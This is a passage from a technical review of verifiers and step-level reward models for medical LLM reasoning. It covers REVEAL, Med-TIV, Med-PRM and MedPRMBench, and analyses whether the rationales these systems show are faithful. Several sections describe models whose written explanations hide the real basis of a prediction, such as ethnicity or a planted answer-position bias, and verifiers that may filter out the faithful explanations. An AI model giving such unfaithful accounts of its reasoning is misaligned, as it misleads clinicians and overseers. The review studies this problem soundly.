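The rationale that listed a glucose level under "hypertriglyceridemia" also cited a muscle enzyme, a cough and advice to stop taking a decongestant. The endocrinologist questioned the decongestant and thought this 40-year-old was at increasing but not yet high risk. REVEAL had rated the risk as high, and the patient was in the group without diabetes.

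In the fourth case, REVEAL predicted low risk for a man with a BMI of 55.7 who did develop diabetes. The rationale cited his normal HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over several months. It also dismissed his BMI as "not significantly higher than his previous measurement".

These comments cannot establish whether the cough or the BMI changed the model's answer. The tests with demographic details come closer, because they altered the input. When the reasoner was given only a patient's gender, it put women at lower risk in some explanations and men in others. Because this premise reversed from one prompt to another, it is unlikely to be the stable basis of the predictions.

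On full MIMIC-IV notes, adding demographic details reversed the racial differences in how often the reasoner predicted diabetes. Its prediction rate for Black patients was 12 percentage points lower than for everyone else without the details and 4 points higher with them. For White patients, the rate went from 10 points higher than for everyone else to 6 points lower.

A perfect predictor would show almost no difference between racial groups on these test sets, because the matching gives each group nearly equal numbers of patients with and without diabetes. On the private data, the gap for Black patients was 9 points with the reasoner and 10 points with REVEAL. White patients got positive predictions 7 points less often than others from the reasoner and 9 points less often from REVEAL, so the verifier did not correct the imbalance.

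### What a verifier can learn from outcome labels

Suppose a training patient later developed diabetes. Her chart gives a BMI of 24, a rising glucose level and a mother with diabetes. The reasoner writes five paths.

| Answer | Rationale | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Her glucose has risen for three years | Correct |
| Yes | Her BMI is 34 (a misreading) | Correct |
| Yes | She has had a cough | Correct |
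| No | Her BMI of 24 is normal | Incorrect |
| No | No relative has diabetes (false) | Incorrect |

The label depends entirely on the answer, so the path that misreads the BMI is labeled "correct" and the one that reads it accurately is labeled "incorrect". For any one patient, all paths with the same answer get the same label, so the training data contain no contrast between a good rationale and a bad one for the same answer. Chaturvedi and colleagues kept only patients whose paths reached both answers so that the verifier would see "both valid and invalid reasoning paths" for each case, but this filter guarantees only that it sees both right and wrong answers.

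Perhaps a verifier could still learn across many patients that certain rationales accompany right answers. A short derivation shows that an ideal verifier would have no use for this. Let x be everything the reasoner reads about a patient, y the true outcome, a the answer in a path and r the rationale. The reasoner produces a and r from x and some random numbers u:

(a, r) = f(x, u)

The random numbers have nothing to do with the patient's future. Once x is known, the answer and rationale therefore add no information about the outcome:

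P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | x)

The label z is 1 if a = y and 0 otherwise. Outcome-supervised training typically adjusts the score s to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

−[z log s + (1 − z) log(1 − s)]

If a fraction q of the paths with a given input are correct, the average loss is −[q log s + (1 − q) log(1 − s)], which is lowest at s = q. The ideal score is therefore the probability that the path is correct, given everything the verifier reads:

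s* = P(z = 1 | x, a, r) = P(y = a | x, a, r) = P(y = a | x)

An ideal verifier's score does not depend on the rationale r. If a patient's record implies a 30% risk of diabetes, the verifier gives 0.3 to every "yes" path and 0.7 to every "no" path.

In the earlier example of a woman with ten paths, the four "high risk" paths had scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.20. An ideal verifier would have given all four the same score, and given each "low risk" path one minus that score. If it estimated her risk at above 50%, the four "high risk" paths would take the top four places and win a top-3 vote. The verifier's estimate would therefore decide the answer, as long as the reasoner supplied enough paths that agreed with it. Because all four would be tied, the choice of rationale to show her doctor would be arbitrary.

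An examination question determines its right answer, so the ideal score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that verification based on outcomes may encourage incorrect reasoning that leads to the correct result. Even perfect training would not remove this problem, because the ideal score depends only on the answer.

The result depends on four assumptions:

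- The verifier reads everything about the patient that the reasoner read.
- The reasoner has no other information about this particular outcome. A model that had memorised an examination's answer key would violate this.
- The label depends only on the answer and the true outcome.
- The verifier estimates the probability perfectly, which would require unlimited training data and a model able to use everything in the record.

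REVEAL nearly satisfies the first three assumptions. Its verifier gets the same notes and demographic line as the reasoner, and the reasoner was not trained on these patients' outcomes. Keeping only patients with both answers does not affect the result, because the selection depends on the record and the random numbers but not on the outcome. The fourth assumption is false for any real verifier, and especially for a small one trained on a few thousand paths.

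### Why a real verifier may still use the rationale

A rationale adds no information to the full record, but it can make information easier to find. Notes from the private hospital average about 1,200 tokens. A small verifier may miss one glucose value in the middle of a note but detect it when the larger model's rationale quotes it. If the verifier extracts only part of the record, h(x), it can estimate P(y = a | h(x), a, r), which can depend on r.

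The verifier may also detect signs of an error. If a rationale gives a BMI of 34 but the chart lists 24, lowering the score is reasonable even for a verifier that cannot judge the patient's risk well by itself. Hedged or rambling text might also indicate that the reasoner's prediction was uncertain.

The same limitations can mislead a verifier. In a small training set, some phrases will appear with right answers by chance. Rationales that are longer or contain more numbers might happen to be right more often at one hospital but not at another. A verifier might also memorise the outcome that goes with a patient's distinctive details, much as Cobbe and colleagues think their verifiers memorised answers.

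Even when a rationale helps the verifier judge an answer, it need not be faithful. A quoted glucose value is useful to the verifier whether or not it influenced the reasoner's answer. Selection could even favour unfaithful rationales. Suppose the reasoner predicts diabetes mainly from ethnicity, and a few of its rationales mention this while the others cite obesity. If predictions with the ethnicity rationales were wrong more often in training, the verifier would give those rationales low scores. The clinician would then see an explanation about obesity because the verifier had filtered out the faithful ones. No study of REVEAL has shown this, but outcome labels do not prevent it.

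### Blanking the rationale

The derivation suggests checking the verifier by deleting the rationale from a reasoning path, keeping the answer, and running the verifier again on the same record. In REVEAL, this would mean keeping the line that predicts "true" or "false" and removing the explanation below it. Repeating this for many patients would show how much the scores change and whether the verifier gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

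| Scores | Accuracy of the verifier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Barely move | Unchanged | The verifier relies on the record and the answer |
| Move | Falls | The rationale helps it recognise right answers |
| Move | Unchanged or better | It responds to wording unrelated to correctness |

A blank rationale is unlike anything in the verifier's training data, so the score might change simply because the input is unfamiliar. Swapping in a rationale from another path that reached the same answer for the same patient avoids this problem. An ideal verifier would return the same score after the swap, but a real one might score a rationale about glucose far above one about a cough.

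Another version is to train a second verifier on paths without rationales. If it performs as well as the first, the rationales contribute nothing to accuracy, even if they change individual scores. Chaturvedi and colleagues did not include such a verifier in their comparison. Their one-billion-parameter classifier is the closest, since it also learns outcomes from the notes without reading rationales. But they trained it on different examples, so its results cannot isolate the effect of the rationales.

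Blanking the rationale tests only whether it affects the verifier. A rationale that raises a path's score can still be a false account of why the reasoner predicted diabetes.

### Does REVEAL inherit interpretability?

Unlike the plain classifier, REVEAL produces readable text from a larger model, and a clinician can compare that text with the chart. Chaturvedi and colleagues object that the classifier "cannot provide reasoning or explanations for its outputs". The same is true of REVEAL's verifier, which is also a one-billion-parameter model that outputs one word. When the ten paths disagree, the verifier's scores can decide the answer.

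If the classifier made the prediction and the eight-billion-parameter model then wrote a justification, the output would look much like REVEAL's, but nobody would call the classifier interpretable. REVEAL differs because its verifier takes the rationales as input before scoring them. Blanking the rationales would measure how much this difference matters.

The researchers also describe REVEAL as distilling the larger model's reasoning into the smaller one. Distillation usually means training a small model to reproduce a larger model's outputs, but REVEAL's verifier learns only to mark those outputs correct or incorrect, using labels from hospital records. They explain how the vote selects an answer but not which of the winning paths supplies the explanation. The claim to inherited interpretability therefore holds only in that the larger model's text can still be read.

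### A verifier that searches medical texts

*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Med-TIV, a newer verifier that can run searches while checking answers to medical examination questions. Its main version is built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The verifier reads a question and a reasoning path, writes an analysis, and can query a search engine covering about 24 million passages from research abstracts and textbooks, which returns three passages per query. After as many searches as it needs, the verifier outputs 1 if it finds no errors in the path and 0 otherwise.

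The derivation still holds when the verifier has access to outside texts. Textbooks help it work out the right answer to a question, but once it has done so, a path's rationale adds nothing.

The researchers trained Med-TIV by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and a program adjusts it towards the more successful ones. The reward for each attempt is

R = R_c × R_f

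R_c is 1 if the final verdict matches the path's label and 0 otherwise. R_f is 1 if the output follows the required format, 0.25 if it is otherwise acceptable but contains too many answer markers, and 0 if the format is wrong. The reward does not depend on whether the searches were useful or the analysis was sound.

The training program compares the reward for each attempt with the average for the same path. If six of eight attempts receive a reward of 1 and two receive 0, the average is 0.75, so the program reinforces the six successful attempts with a weight of +0.25 and discourages the other two with −0.75. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that path. For Med-TIV, Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only paths on which the verifier's attempts received different rewards, and drew new paths until they had 20,000 for each of two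 training rounds. REVEAL's filter instead selects patients for whom the reasoner gives conflicting answers.

The researchers sampled up to 32 paths per question and took a majority vote among those the verifier approved. The table gives the percentage of MedQA questions each system answered correctly.

| Reasoner | One path | Plain vote | Vote among approved paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 75.3 |
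| AlphaMed 7B | 71.0 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.2 | 75.3 | 76.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 23.5% gain for the first model, relative to its starting accuracy. That is 14.3 percentage points, of which plain voting accounts for 5.4. For the largest reasoner, the verifier added only 0.7 percentage points over plain voting. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, the reported 32.0% gain is a rise in accuracy from 12.2% to 16.0%.

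Search contributed little. In a separate comparison on MedQA, a verifier trained without search raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search raised it to 70.5%. Much of the benefit may come from the verifier's own medical knowledge, since its underlying model, Llama 3.1, scores 70.9% on MedQA on its own, about 10 points above the smaller Qwen model.

The one verification the researchers print in full fits this explanation. A man being treated for bladder cancer develops ringing in his ears, and the question is how the responsible drug works. The reasoning path attributes the ringing to taxanes, a class of drugs, and chooses option B. The verifier looks up the side effects of cisplatin, a standard drug for this cancer, goes through all four options, concludes that the answer is D, and rejects the path. It catches a real medical mistake, but does so by solving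 the question itself and comparing answers.

### What Med-TIV's labels record

Med-TIV's verifier is instructed to judge whether a reasoning path contains errors, and Zhang and colleagues describe their path labels as "human-annotated". The labels come from a dataset that Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) built in *Med-PRM* to train a verifier that judges individual steps. A language model labelled those steps, and Yun and colleagues report expert annotations for only 180 of them. They also write that conventional labelling of whole paths "only considers the final answer".

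The path labels in the dataset therefore most likely record whether the path chose the option in the examination's answer key. People wrote the key, but they did not check 20,000 reasoning paths for errors. If the labels do come from the key, a path that reaches the correct option, D, through a false claim about cisplatin is labeled "free of errors", and the verifier is rewarded for approving it.

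Zhang and colleagues argue that Med-TIV is more interpretable than verifiers that return only a number, because it writes a critique and cites evidence. Unlike REVEAL's explanations, the critique comes before the verdict and so can influence it. But the reward depends only on the verdict and the format. A critique that rejects a wrong answer for the wrong reason gets the same reward as one that finds the actual error, so the critique's own faithfulness needs testing.

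## Verifiers trained to judge each reasoning step

A reasoning path can contain invented evidence and still receive a good outcome label. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a path with a made-up blood test result in its fifth step. Two later steps rely on that result, but the path still ends in the correct diagnosis, a tumour called an immature teratoma. A verifier trained on final answers would learn to approve this path. Developers can instead label each step separately and train a *step-level verifier*, also called a process reward model, to predict those labels.

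### From step scores to a path score

The prompt usually asks the reasoner for numbered steps, so a program can split the path and insert a special marker after each one. Let yᵢ be 1 if step i has the label "good" and 0 otherwise. The verifier reads the question or patient record and the steps so far. At each marker it outputs rᵢ, its estimate of the probability that the step is good. Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as for outcome labels, added up over the K steps of the path:

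L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

Step labels depend on each step's content, so even an ideal step-level verifier has to read the reasoning text, which an ideal outcome-supervised verifier does not have to do.

To choose between paths, the system still needs one score for each path. Three ways of combining the step scores are common:

- minimum: S = min(r₁, …, r_K)
- product: S = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_K
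- mean: S = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

The verifier scores two four-step reasoning paths for the invented 52-year-old woman with a BMI of 24, a rising glucose level and diabetes in a past pregnancy.

| Step | Path A | Score | Path B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her glucose rose from 96 to 108 | 0.95 | Her BMI of 24 is normal | 0.75 |
| 2 | Her BMI of 34 is in the obese range | 0.40 | A glucose of 108 is below the threshold for diabetes | 0.70 |
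| 3 | Her mother has type 2 diabetes | 0.95 | Her diabetes in pregnancy went away after the birth | 0.70 |
| 4 | Her risk is high | 0.95 | Her risk is low | 0.65 |
| Minimum | | 0.40 | | **0.65** |
| Product | | **0.34** | | 0.24 |
| Mean | | **0.81** | | 0.70 |

Under the minimum rule, path A loses because of the misread BMI, and the system answers "low". Under the product or the mean, the system answers "high" and shows the clinician a rationale that contains the false BMI.

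If each rᵢ is the probability that step i is right given that all the earlier steps were, the product is the probability that the whole path is right. The product also penalises length, so ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, while four give 0.81. The mean doesn't penalise length, but it can stay high despite a bad step if the other steps score well.

### Labels from human annotators

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI researchers Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) showed how much step labels could help in mathematics. They trained a verifier on about 800,000 human labels covering 75,000 solutions. Annotators labelled a step neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to check, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. They knew the right final answer but did not see a reference solution, and for most of the data they stopped at the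 first negative step. The researchers mainly gave them solutions that the current verifier rated highly despite a wrong answer, since each contained a mistake the verifier had missed.

The resulting verifier picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 newer examination questions in science and mathematics, best-of-100 selection reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-supervised verifier and 61.3% for a majority vote. The step-level and outcome-supervised verifiers were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. To save money, they used the large step-level verifier instead of human annotators. Step labels again did clearly better than outcome labels at every training set size.

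Lightman and colleagues write that step labels are more likely to produce interpretable reasoning because they encourage a process "endorsed by humans". Like endorsement by a panel of physicians, this is evidence that the reasoning is plausible and perhaps correct, but not that it is faithful.

### Labels from continuations

Human step labels are expensive, and in medicine the annotators would have to be clinicians. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to do without annotators if the final answer is known. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate it, they give the path up to that step to a second language model, which finishes the solution N times (eight in their experiments). With a* as the correct answer and aⱼ as the answer of continuation j, the *soft label* is the share of continuations that succeed:

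y = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[aⱼ = a*]

The *hard label* is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. *Math-Shepherd* trained its verifier on hard labels and scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Choosing among 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter model, the verifier picked a correct one for 47.0% of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome-supervised verifier and 45.4% for a plain vote. Weighting the vote by the step-level scores raised the figure to 48.1%.

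Continuation labels would work poorly for risk prediction. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random gets at least one right answer in eight tries 99.6% of the time, so almost every step would get a positive hard label. Soft labels can favour false statements. If a patient with a BMI of 24 later developed diabetes, a step that misreads her BMI as 34 would push more continuations towards "yes" and get a higher label than a step that reads it correctly. The method would fail entirely with REVEAL's format, which puts the prediction before the explanation, because every continuation would keep the prediction already given.

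### Labels from a judge with medical texts

Continuation labels can also be too low for correct steps. Yun and colleagues illustrate this with an examination question about a woman who has double vision, a fast pulse and an enlarged thyroid gland. The reasoner's first two steps correctly connect her symptoms with thyroid disease, and medical experts approved both. A later step wrongly attributes her eye complaints to an overactive sympathetic nervous system, when the cause is material building up in the eye socket, and the path ends in the wrong answer. The first two steps received soft labels of only 0 and 0.125, because at most one of the eight continuations from each step reached the correct answer.

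Their system, Med-PRM, replaces continuations with a language model that judges each step using medical texts. The training questions were the 10,178 in MedQA's training set and 500 from each of three other medical datasets. A reasoner generated 16 paths per question. Yun and colleagues kept those with three to nine steps and limited the number with correct answers so that these would not dominate the data.

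For each question, a search program collected 100 documents from each of four collections: clinical guidelines, a medical reference work, textbooks and texts on rare diseases. A second program kept the 32 most relevant. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then received the question, the correct answer, a reasoning path and as many of these documents as would fit, and labelled each step in the path 1 or 0. Labelling the whole training set cost about $20.

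The judge had to give 0 to any step that lacked logical coherence or a basis in medical evidence, or if the explanation did "not match the provided ground truth". The prompt that Yun and colleagues print asks for an assessment of "wrong solutions", so the judge was told in advance that the path had failed. This is a reasonable aid for an examination question, but in risk prediction it would introduce hindsight bias. A careful argument that a patient was at low risk could lose marks because she happened to develop diabetes years later.

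The verifier is Llama 3.1 8B. It reads the documents, the question and the reasoning path, but not the correct answer. The worst step determines the path's score.

Yun and colleagues compared Med-PRM with verifiers trained on continuation labels for the same task. They sampled 64 reasoning paths per question from Llama 3.1. Average accuracy across seven medical benchmarks was 64.8% for a single path and 70.0% for a plain vote among the 64 paths.

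| Labels used to train the verifier | Best-of-64 | Score-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations, hard | 67.5 | 70.6 |
| Continuations, soft | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| Judge with medical texts (Med-PRM) | 72.4 | 72.7 |

When the verifier was trained on continuation labels, picking the single best path did worse than voting without a verifier. Med-PRM beat the plain vote with both selection methods, by 2.4 and 2.6 points. A version without the medical texts also beat the verifier trained on continuation labels, so part of the gain comes from having a language model judge the steps.

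The best-known result is a larger gain, but more of it comes from voting. Med-PRM and the medical reasoner Meerkat together reached 80.35% on MedQA. Yun and colleagues describe this as the first score above 80% for models of this size. Single reasoning paths from Meerkat averaged 66.65% and a plain vote reached 76.04%, so voting alone accounts for 9.4 of the 13.7 points gained.

Two senior medical students graded 180 steps to check the labels, and a physician with four years of experience settled their disagreements. On questions that were easy for the reasoner, the judge's labels correlated at 0.74 with the experts' grades, compared with 0.64 for soft labels and 0.70 for hard ones. On difficult questions, the correlations were 0.71 for the judge's labels, 0.34 for soft labels and 0.31 for hard ones. The steps came from only six questions, three easy and three difficult, so the exact figures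 could change considerably with other questions. The experts graded factual accuracy, relevance to the problem and logical coherence, all of which they could assess from the text alone.

A judge's labels also depend on how its instructions define a good step, and two careful judges may not agree. *VersaPRM* (2025) requires a good step to be correct, appropriate, insightful, and verifiable with common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick look at a reference, so a true step that takes long to check counts as bad. This rewards text that readers can easily follow, which brings the label closer to plausibility. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies question answering with a search engine, not medicine, reports that human graders agreed with a model judge on 84% of steps. When a stronger model audited the same kind of labels, agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for steps that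 gave an answer but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps, which a clinician would read as the explanation.

A few tasks have guidelines precise enough for a program to replace the judge, though predicting whether someone will develop diabetes is not one of them. *Beyond Outcome Verification* uses such a program for risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers follow set criteria to rate how far flaws in a medical study could distort its results. The program applies fixed rules to check each of the model's intermediate decisions during training. The resulting models had an F1 score 6.5% higher than models rewarded only for the final rating.

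### Labels from deliberate errors

A developer can create training labels by damaging some sentences in a good text and recording which ones were damaged. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, did this for notes that a language model writes from a conversation between doctor and patient. They used the "assessment and plan", the part of a note that lists the patient's problems and the plan for each. The labels bear directly on grounding because the conversation either supports each sentence or does not, although these notes do not explain a prediction.

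Physicians helped define the steps. Each problem heading and each sentence below it is a step. The researchers added completeness steps, one after each problem and one after the whole list, with labels that record whether anything is missing. A final step rates the note overall. Without the completeness steps, a verifier might favour short notes that avoid mistakes by leaving things out.

They then introduced four kinds of error:

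- factual inaccuracy, such as "left" for "right" or six months for one month
- hallucination, meaning a symptom, test or treatment that nobody mentioned
- unhelpfulness, meaning vague or confusing wording
- incompleteness, made by deleting a sentence or a whole problem

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the false and vague sentences, and a program swapped them into the reference notes at random. It also replaced some of the correct sentences with paraphrases, so that new wording alone would not signal an error. The 1,272 conversations yielded 9,680 damaged notes with about five errors each.

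Everything left undamaged was labeled "good". An earlier Gemini model wrote the reference notes in a format that internal medicine physicians had recommended, and the conversations were also synthetic. Any mistake already in a reference note therefore counted as correct.

The verifier, again based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, multiplies its step scores. In one example, about a man with neck pain after a car accident, it gave 0.007 to a sentence asking him to return in a month, when the doctor had said a week. It gave a plan that left out an MRI scan 0.11 for completeness. Over 80 test conversations, the verifier picked out the undamaged note from damaged versions 98.8% of the time, compared with 93.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

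Predicting which notes physicians prefer was much harder. Given three notes, none deliberately damaged, the verifier chose the physicians' preferred note in 56.2% of 80 cases, compared with 33% expected by chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it in 50.0%, a difference of five cases.

Wang and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the step scores on this task:

| Rule | Preferred note chosen (%) |
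|---|---|
| Product | 56.2 |
| Mean | 55.0 |
| Score of the final step only | 51.2 |
| Geometric mean | 50.0 |
| Minimum | 45.0 |
| Number of steps scoring above 0.5 | 38.8 |
| Sum | 37.5 |

The geometric mean is the product corrected for the number of steps. It did worse than the plain product, so some of the product's success may come from favouring shorter notes. The sum and the count, which favour longer notes, came last. The minimum, which Med-PRM uses, was 11 points behind the product, so a rule that suits examination questions may not suit notes. With only 80 cases, these results are suggestive at best.

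Nine physicians then took part in a reading study. The reasoner wrote 2,000 notes for each of 40 conversations, and different versions of the verifier chose the ones they rated highest. At least three physicians compared each pair of choices without knowing which version had chosen which note. Versions that did well at spotting damage and predicting preferences chose better notes, and predicting preferences seemed to matter more. All nine physicians practised internal medicine. The researchers also asked obstetricians and emergency physicians for their preferences, and they often disagreed with the internists about how long a note should be and whom it should address. A verifier that has learned what one group of physicians finds convincing may therefore not choose the notes another group prefers.

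Errors are easier to define in formal logic. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) generates correct and faulty chains of symbolic reasoning, in which a program can check whether each step follows from the ones before it. "Counterfactual" here means an altered chain, whereas in tests of faithfulness it means an altered input, given to the reasoner to see whether its answer changes.

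### How well step-level verifiers find medical errors

MedPRMBench deliberately damages reasoning on a larger scale, mainly to test verifiers. For each of 6,500 medical questions, Zheng and colleagues paired a correct chain of reasoning with a damaged one, which gave 113,910 labelled steps. The damaged chains average 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are wrong. The 14 error types include an invented finding, an altered number, an overconfident claim, advice that ignores the patient's circumstances, a missed safety check, a skipped prerequisite and a list of possible diagnoses that is too narrow.

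Language models wrote the errors and 86 physicians reviewed them. In a blinded check of 1,000 chains, physicians agreed on 84.7% of steps, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.69. Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models rated it consistent, and they dropped 1,600 candidate questions whose corrections failed this vote. The vote filters out careless corrections, but it also removes cases in which a physician noticed something that most of the models missed.

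The main measure, PRMScore, averages two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. A verifier that approves every step gets 38.5.

| Verifier | Wrong steps flagged (%) | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with instructions only | 79.0 | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with instructions only | 82.5 | 73.7 |
| QwQ-32B, with instructions only | 85.7 | 39.0 |
| Med-PRM | 83.8 | 56.1 |
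| Verifier trained on MedPRMBench's own data | 75.7 | 86.6 |

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, flagged the most errors in the table because it flagged nearly every step, accepting only 15.9% of the correct ones. Med-PRM's two figures suggest that it also rejected well over half of the correct steps. It may still rank paths well, since ranking depends on relative scores, but a clinician could not treat a low score as a sign that a particular step is wrong.

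The verifier with the highest PRMScore, an eight-billion-parameter model, had the advantage of training on 6,870 other questions with errors of the same 14 types, inserted in the same way. When physicians had not reviewed those training questions, the share of wrong steps it found fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the share of sound chains with at least one false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. The verifier found 81% of the errors in chains written by experts but only 69% in chains written by language models, which are the kind clinical systems will mostly have to check.

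This verifier's detection rate depended on the type of error. It caught 97.5% of altered numbers and 95.5% of irrelevant distractors, but only 68.8% of missed safety checks and 53.4% of skipped prerequisites. Unlike a wrong number, a missing safety check leaves no text for the verifier to mark. Including chains with missed safety checks in the training data raised detection of these errors by 20 points but also increased false alarms.

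The verifier's skill at finding errors did little to improve answers. Zheng and colleagues had three reasoners each write 64 paths for every question in two examination datasets. Weighting the vote by the verifier's scores beat a plain vote in all six combinations of reasoner and dataset, but by no more than 1.1 percentage points. Best-of-64 selection did worse than a plain vote in five of the six. One possible reason is that the errors in MedPRMBench are deliberate and may look different from the mistakes that arise naturally in sampled paths.

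### Retraining the reasoner with step scores

A verifier's scores can also change the reasoner. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, use Med-PRM to adjust a reasoner on test questions without seeing the right answers. For each question, the reasoner writes several paths. Path i receives the score of its worst step, Sᵢ, which a formula converts into a weight between 0 and 1:

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Sᵢ − β)))

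The weight is one half when Sᵢ equals β, and α sets how steeply it rises around that point. A weighted vote then picks a provisional answer. Paths that reach that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded paths more likely.

Fan and colleagues describe this as replacing the majority vote with "step-wise rewards", but the reward depends only on the final answer. A path with an invented test result gets the same reward as a sound one if both match the provisional answer. Training with outcome labels has the same flaw, but here the provisional answer may also be wrong.

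With best-of-N selection, the updated reasoner scored 73.0% on MedQA, compared with 71.4% for Med-PRM with an unchanged reasoner. On DDXPlus, a set of synthetic diagnostic cases, the scores were 83% and 79%. Most of the paper's MedQA percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 126. If the test had 126 questions, the MedQA gain was two questions. When answers were chosen by a plain vote, the reasoner scored 68.25% on MedQA both before and after the update.

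### What each kind of label can reward

| Source of labels | A step is good if | Properties it can reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | A person finds it correct and reasonable | Plausible and medically correct; grounded if they check the record |
| Continuations | A model can still reach the right answer from it | None directly; correct steps often help |
| Judge with medical texts | It is coherent and fits the texts and the answer key | Medically correct; grounded if the judge also checks the record |
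| Deliberate errors | Nobody has damaged it | Grounded or medically correct, depending on the errors; plausible if vague wording counts as an error |

No row includes faithfulness. Human annotators, the judge and the program that inserts errors all work from the same three things: the patient's record or question x, the steps up to the one in question, and some reference material t, such as an answer key, a textbook or an undamaged note. Their label is a function of these:

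yᵢ = g(x, s₁, …, sᵢ, t)

Suppose two reasoners write the same words about the invented 47-year-old man with a BMI of 34. One predicts diabetes because of his weight, and the other because the prompt gives his ethnicity as Hispanic. The inputs to g are identical, so every step gets the same label, and a verifier trained on these labels will give both paths the same score. The step "The patient's BMI of 34 is in the obese range" counts as good in both cases, although it is a faithful reason only for the first reasoner.

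Continuation labels do depend on how a language model behaves after reading a step. If the share of successful continuations jumps from 40% to 90% when a step is added, the step has probably influenced the model that wrote them. But that model may not be the reasoner, and the training label records only the 90%, not the increase from 40%. In the man's case, the model that writes the continuations also reads the ethnicity line. If that line leads it to answer "yes" whatever the steps contain, and the man did develop diabetes, then all eight continuations succeed and the sentence about his BMI gets a perfect label even though it had no effect.

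MedPRMBench's 14 error types have the same gap. They include inventing a finding and leaving out a safety check, but not leaving out the factor that decided the answer. A physician reviewing the man's path could not label that omission, because neither the path nor the chart shows which factor decided the answer.

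## Testing whether a stated rationale drives the prediction

Researchers have to change something and run the model again to find out which factor decided its answer. The table applies the four main tests to the invented 47-year-old man. The model's rationale cites his BMI of 34, but the ethnicity field decided its prediction.

| Test | Change | Meaning of a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a cited finding | Delete the BMI from the notes | The answer depended on the BMI in the record |
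| Edit or cut the reasoning | Turn "BMI of 34" into "BMI of 22" in the model's own text and let it finish | The answer depended on that sentence |
| Plant a hint | Add a line asserting that he will not develop diabetes | The hint had an influence, and the researcher checks whether the rationale mentions it |
| Change a concept | Replace "Hispanic" with "non-Hispanic" and leave the rest alone | The answer depended on ethnicity |

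In his case, the reruns expose the rationale, but real models seldom give such clean results.

Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for this work. In one, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team rearranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that option even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the written reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

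In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues kept the question the same but altered the model's reasoning by inserting mistakes, cutting the text short or paraphrasing it. They then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer when its reasoning is cut off after the first step, it did not need the later steps. In some cases the models reached the right answer despite an error in the preceding steps.

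### Removing a finding that the rationale cites

In March 2026, Afolabi and colleagues published a medical version of the removal test. They gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each model wrote an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with a "redacted" marker and ran the model again. The answer changed after 10% of the removals for ChatGPT, 12% for Claude and 11% for Gemini. The researchers concluded that the stated steps often do not drive the prediction.

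They describe this as removing reasoning steps, but the redactions remove text from the question. On the second run, the model writes new reasoning about a shorter question, and the experiment never alters the reasoning behind the first answer. The experiment therefore tests whether the answer depends on a finding in the case, but not whether it depends on the sentence the model wrote about that finding, because the model could have read the finding straight from the question.

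Some redactions also removed little information. In the published example, a baby boy has repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which suggest a rare immune disorder called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned several hospital stays for bacterial infections. If the diagnosis stays the same after this edit, the infections may still have influenced it.

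Not every changed answer points to a cause, either. The researchers used the default settings, under which two runs on the same question can give different answers. If a model gives one of two answers 95% of the time, two runs will differ 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), which is close to the rates they found. The experiment did not include repeat runs on the unaltered questions, which would have shown how much of the 10% was noise.

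Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals "improved predictions more often than [they] harmed them", and take this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. For ChatGPT, a removal corrected a wrong answer 31% of the time and spoiled a right answer 5% of the time. But ChatGPT had answered only 8 questions wrongly and 92 correctly, so removals corrected about 2.5 answers (31% of 8) and spoiled about 4.6 (5% of 92). Accuracy fell from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT, from 89% to 84% for Gemini, and from 86% to 78% for Claude.

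### When either of two findings is enough

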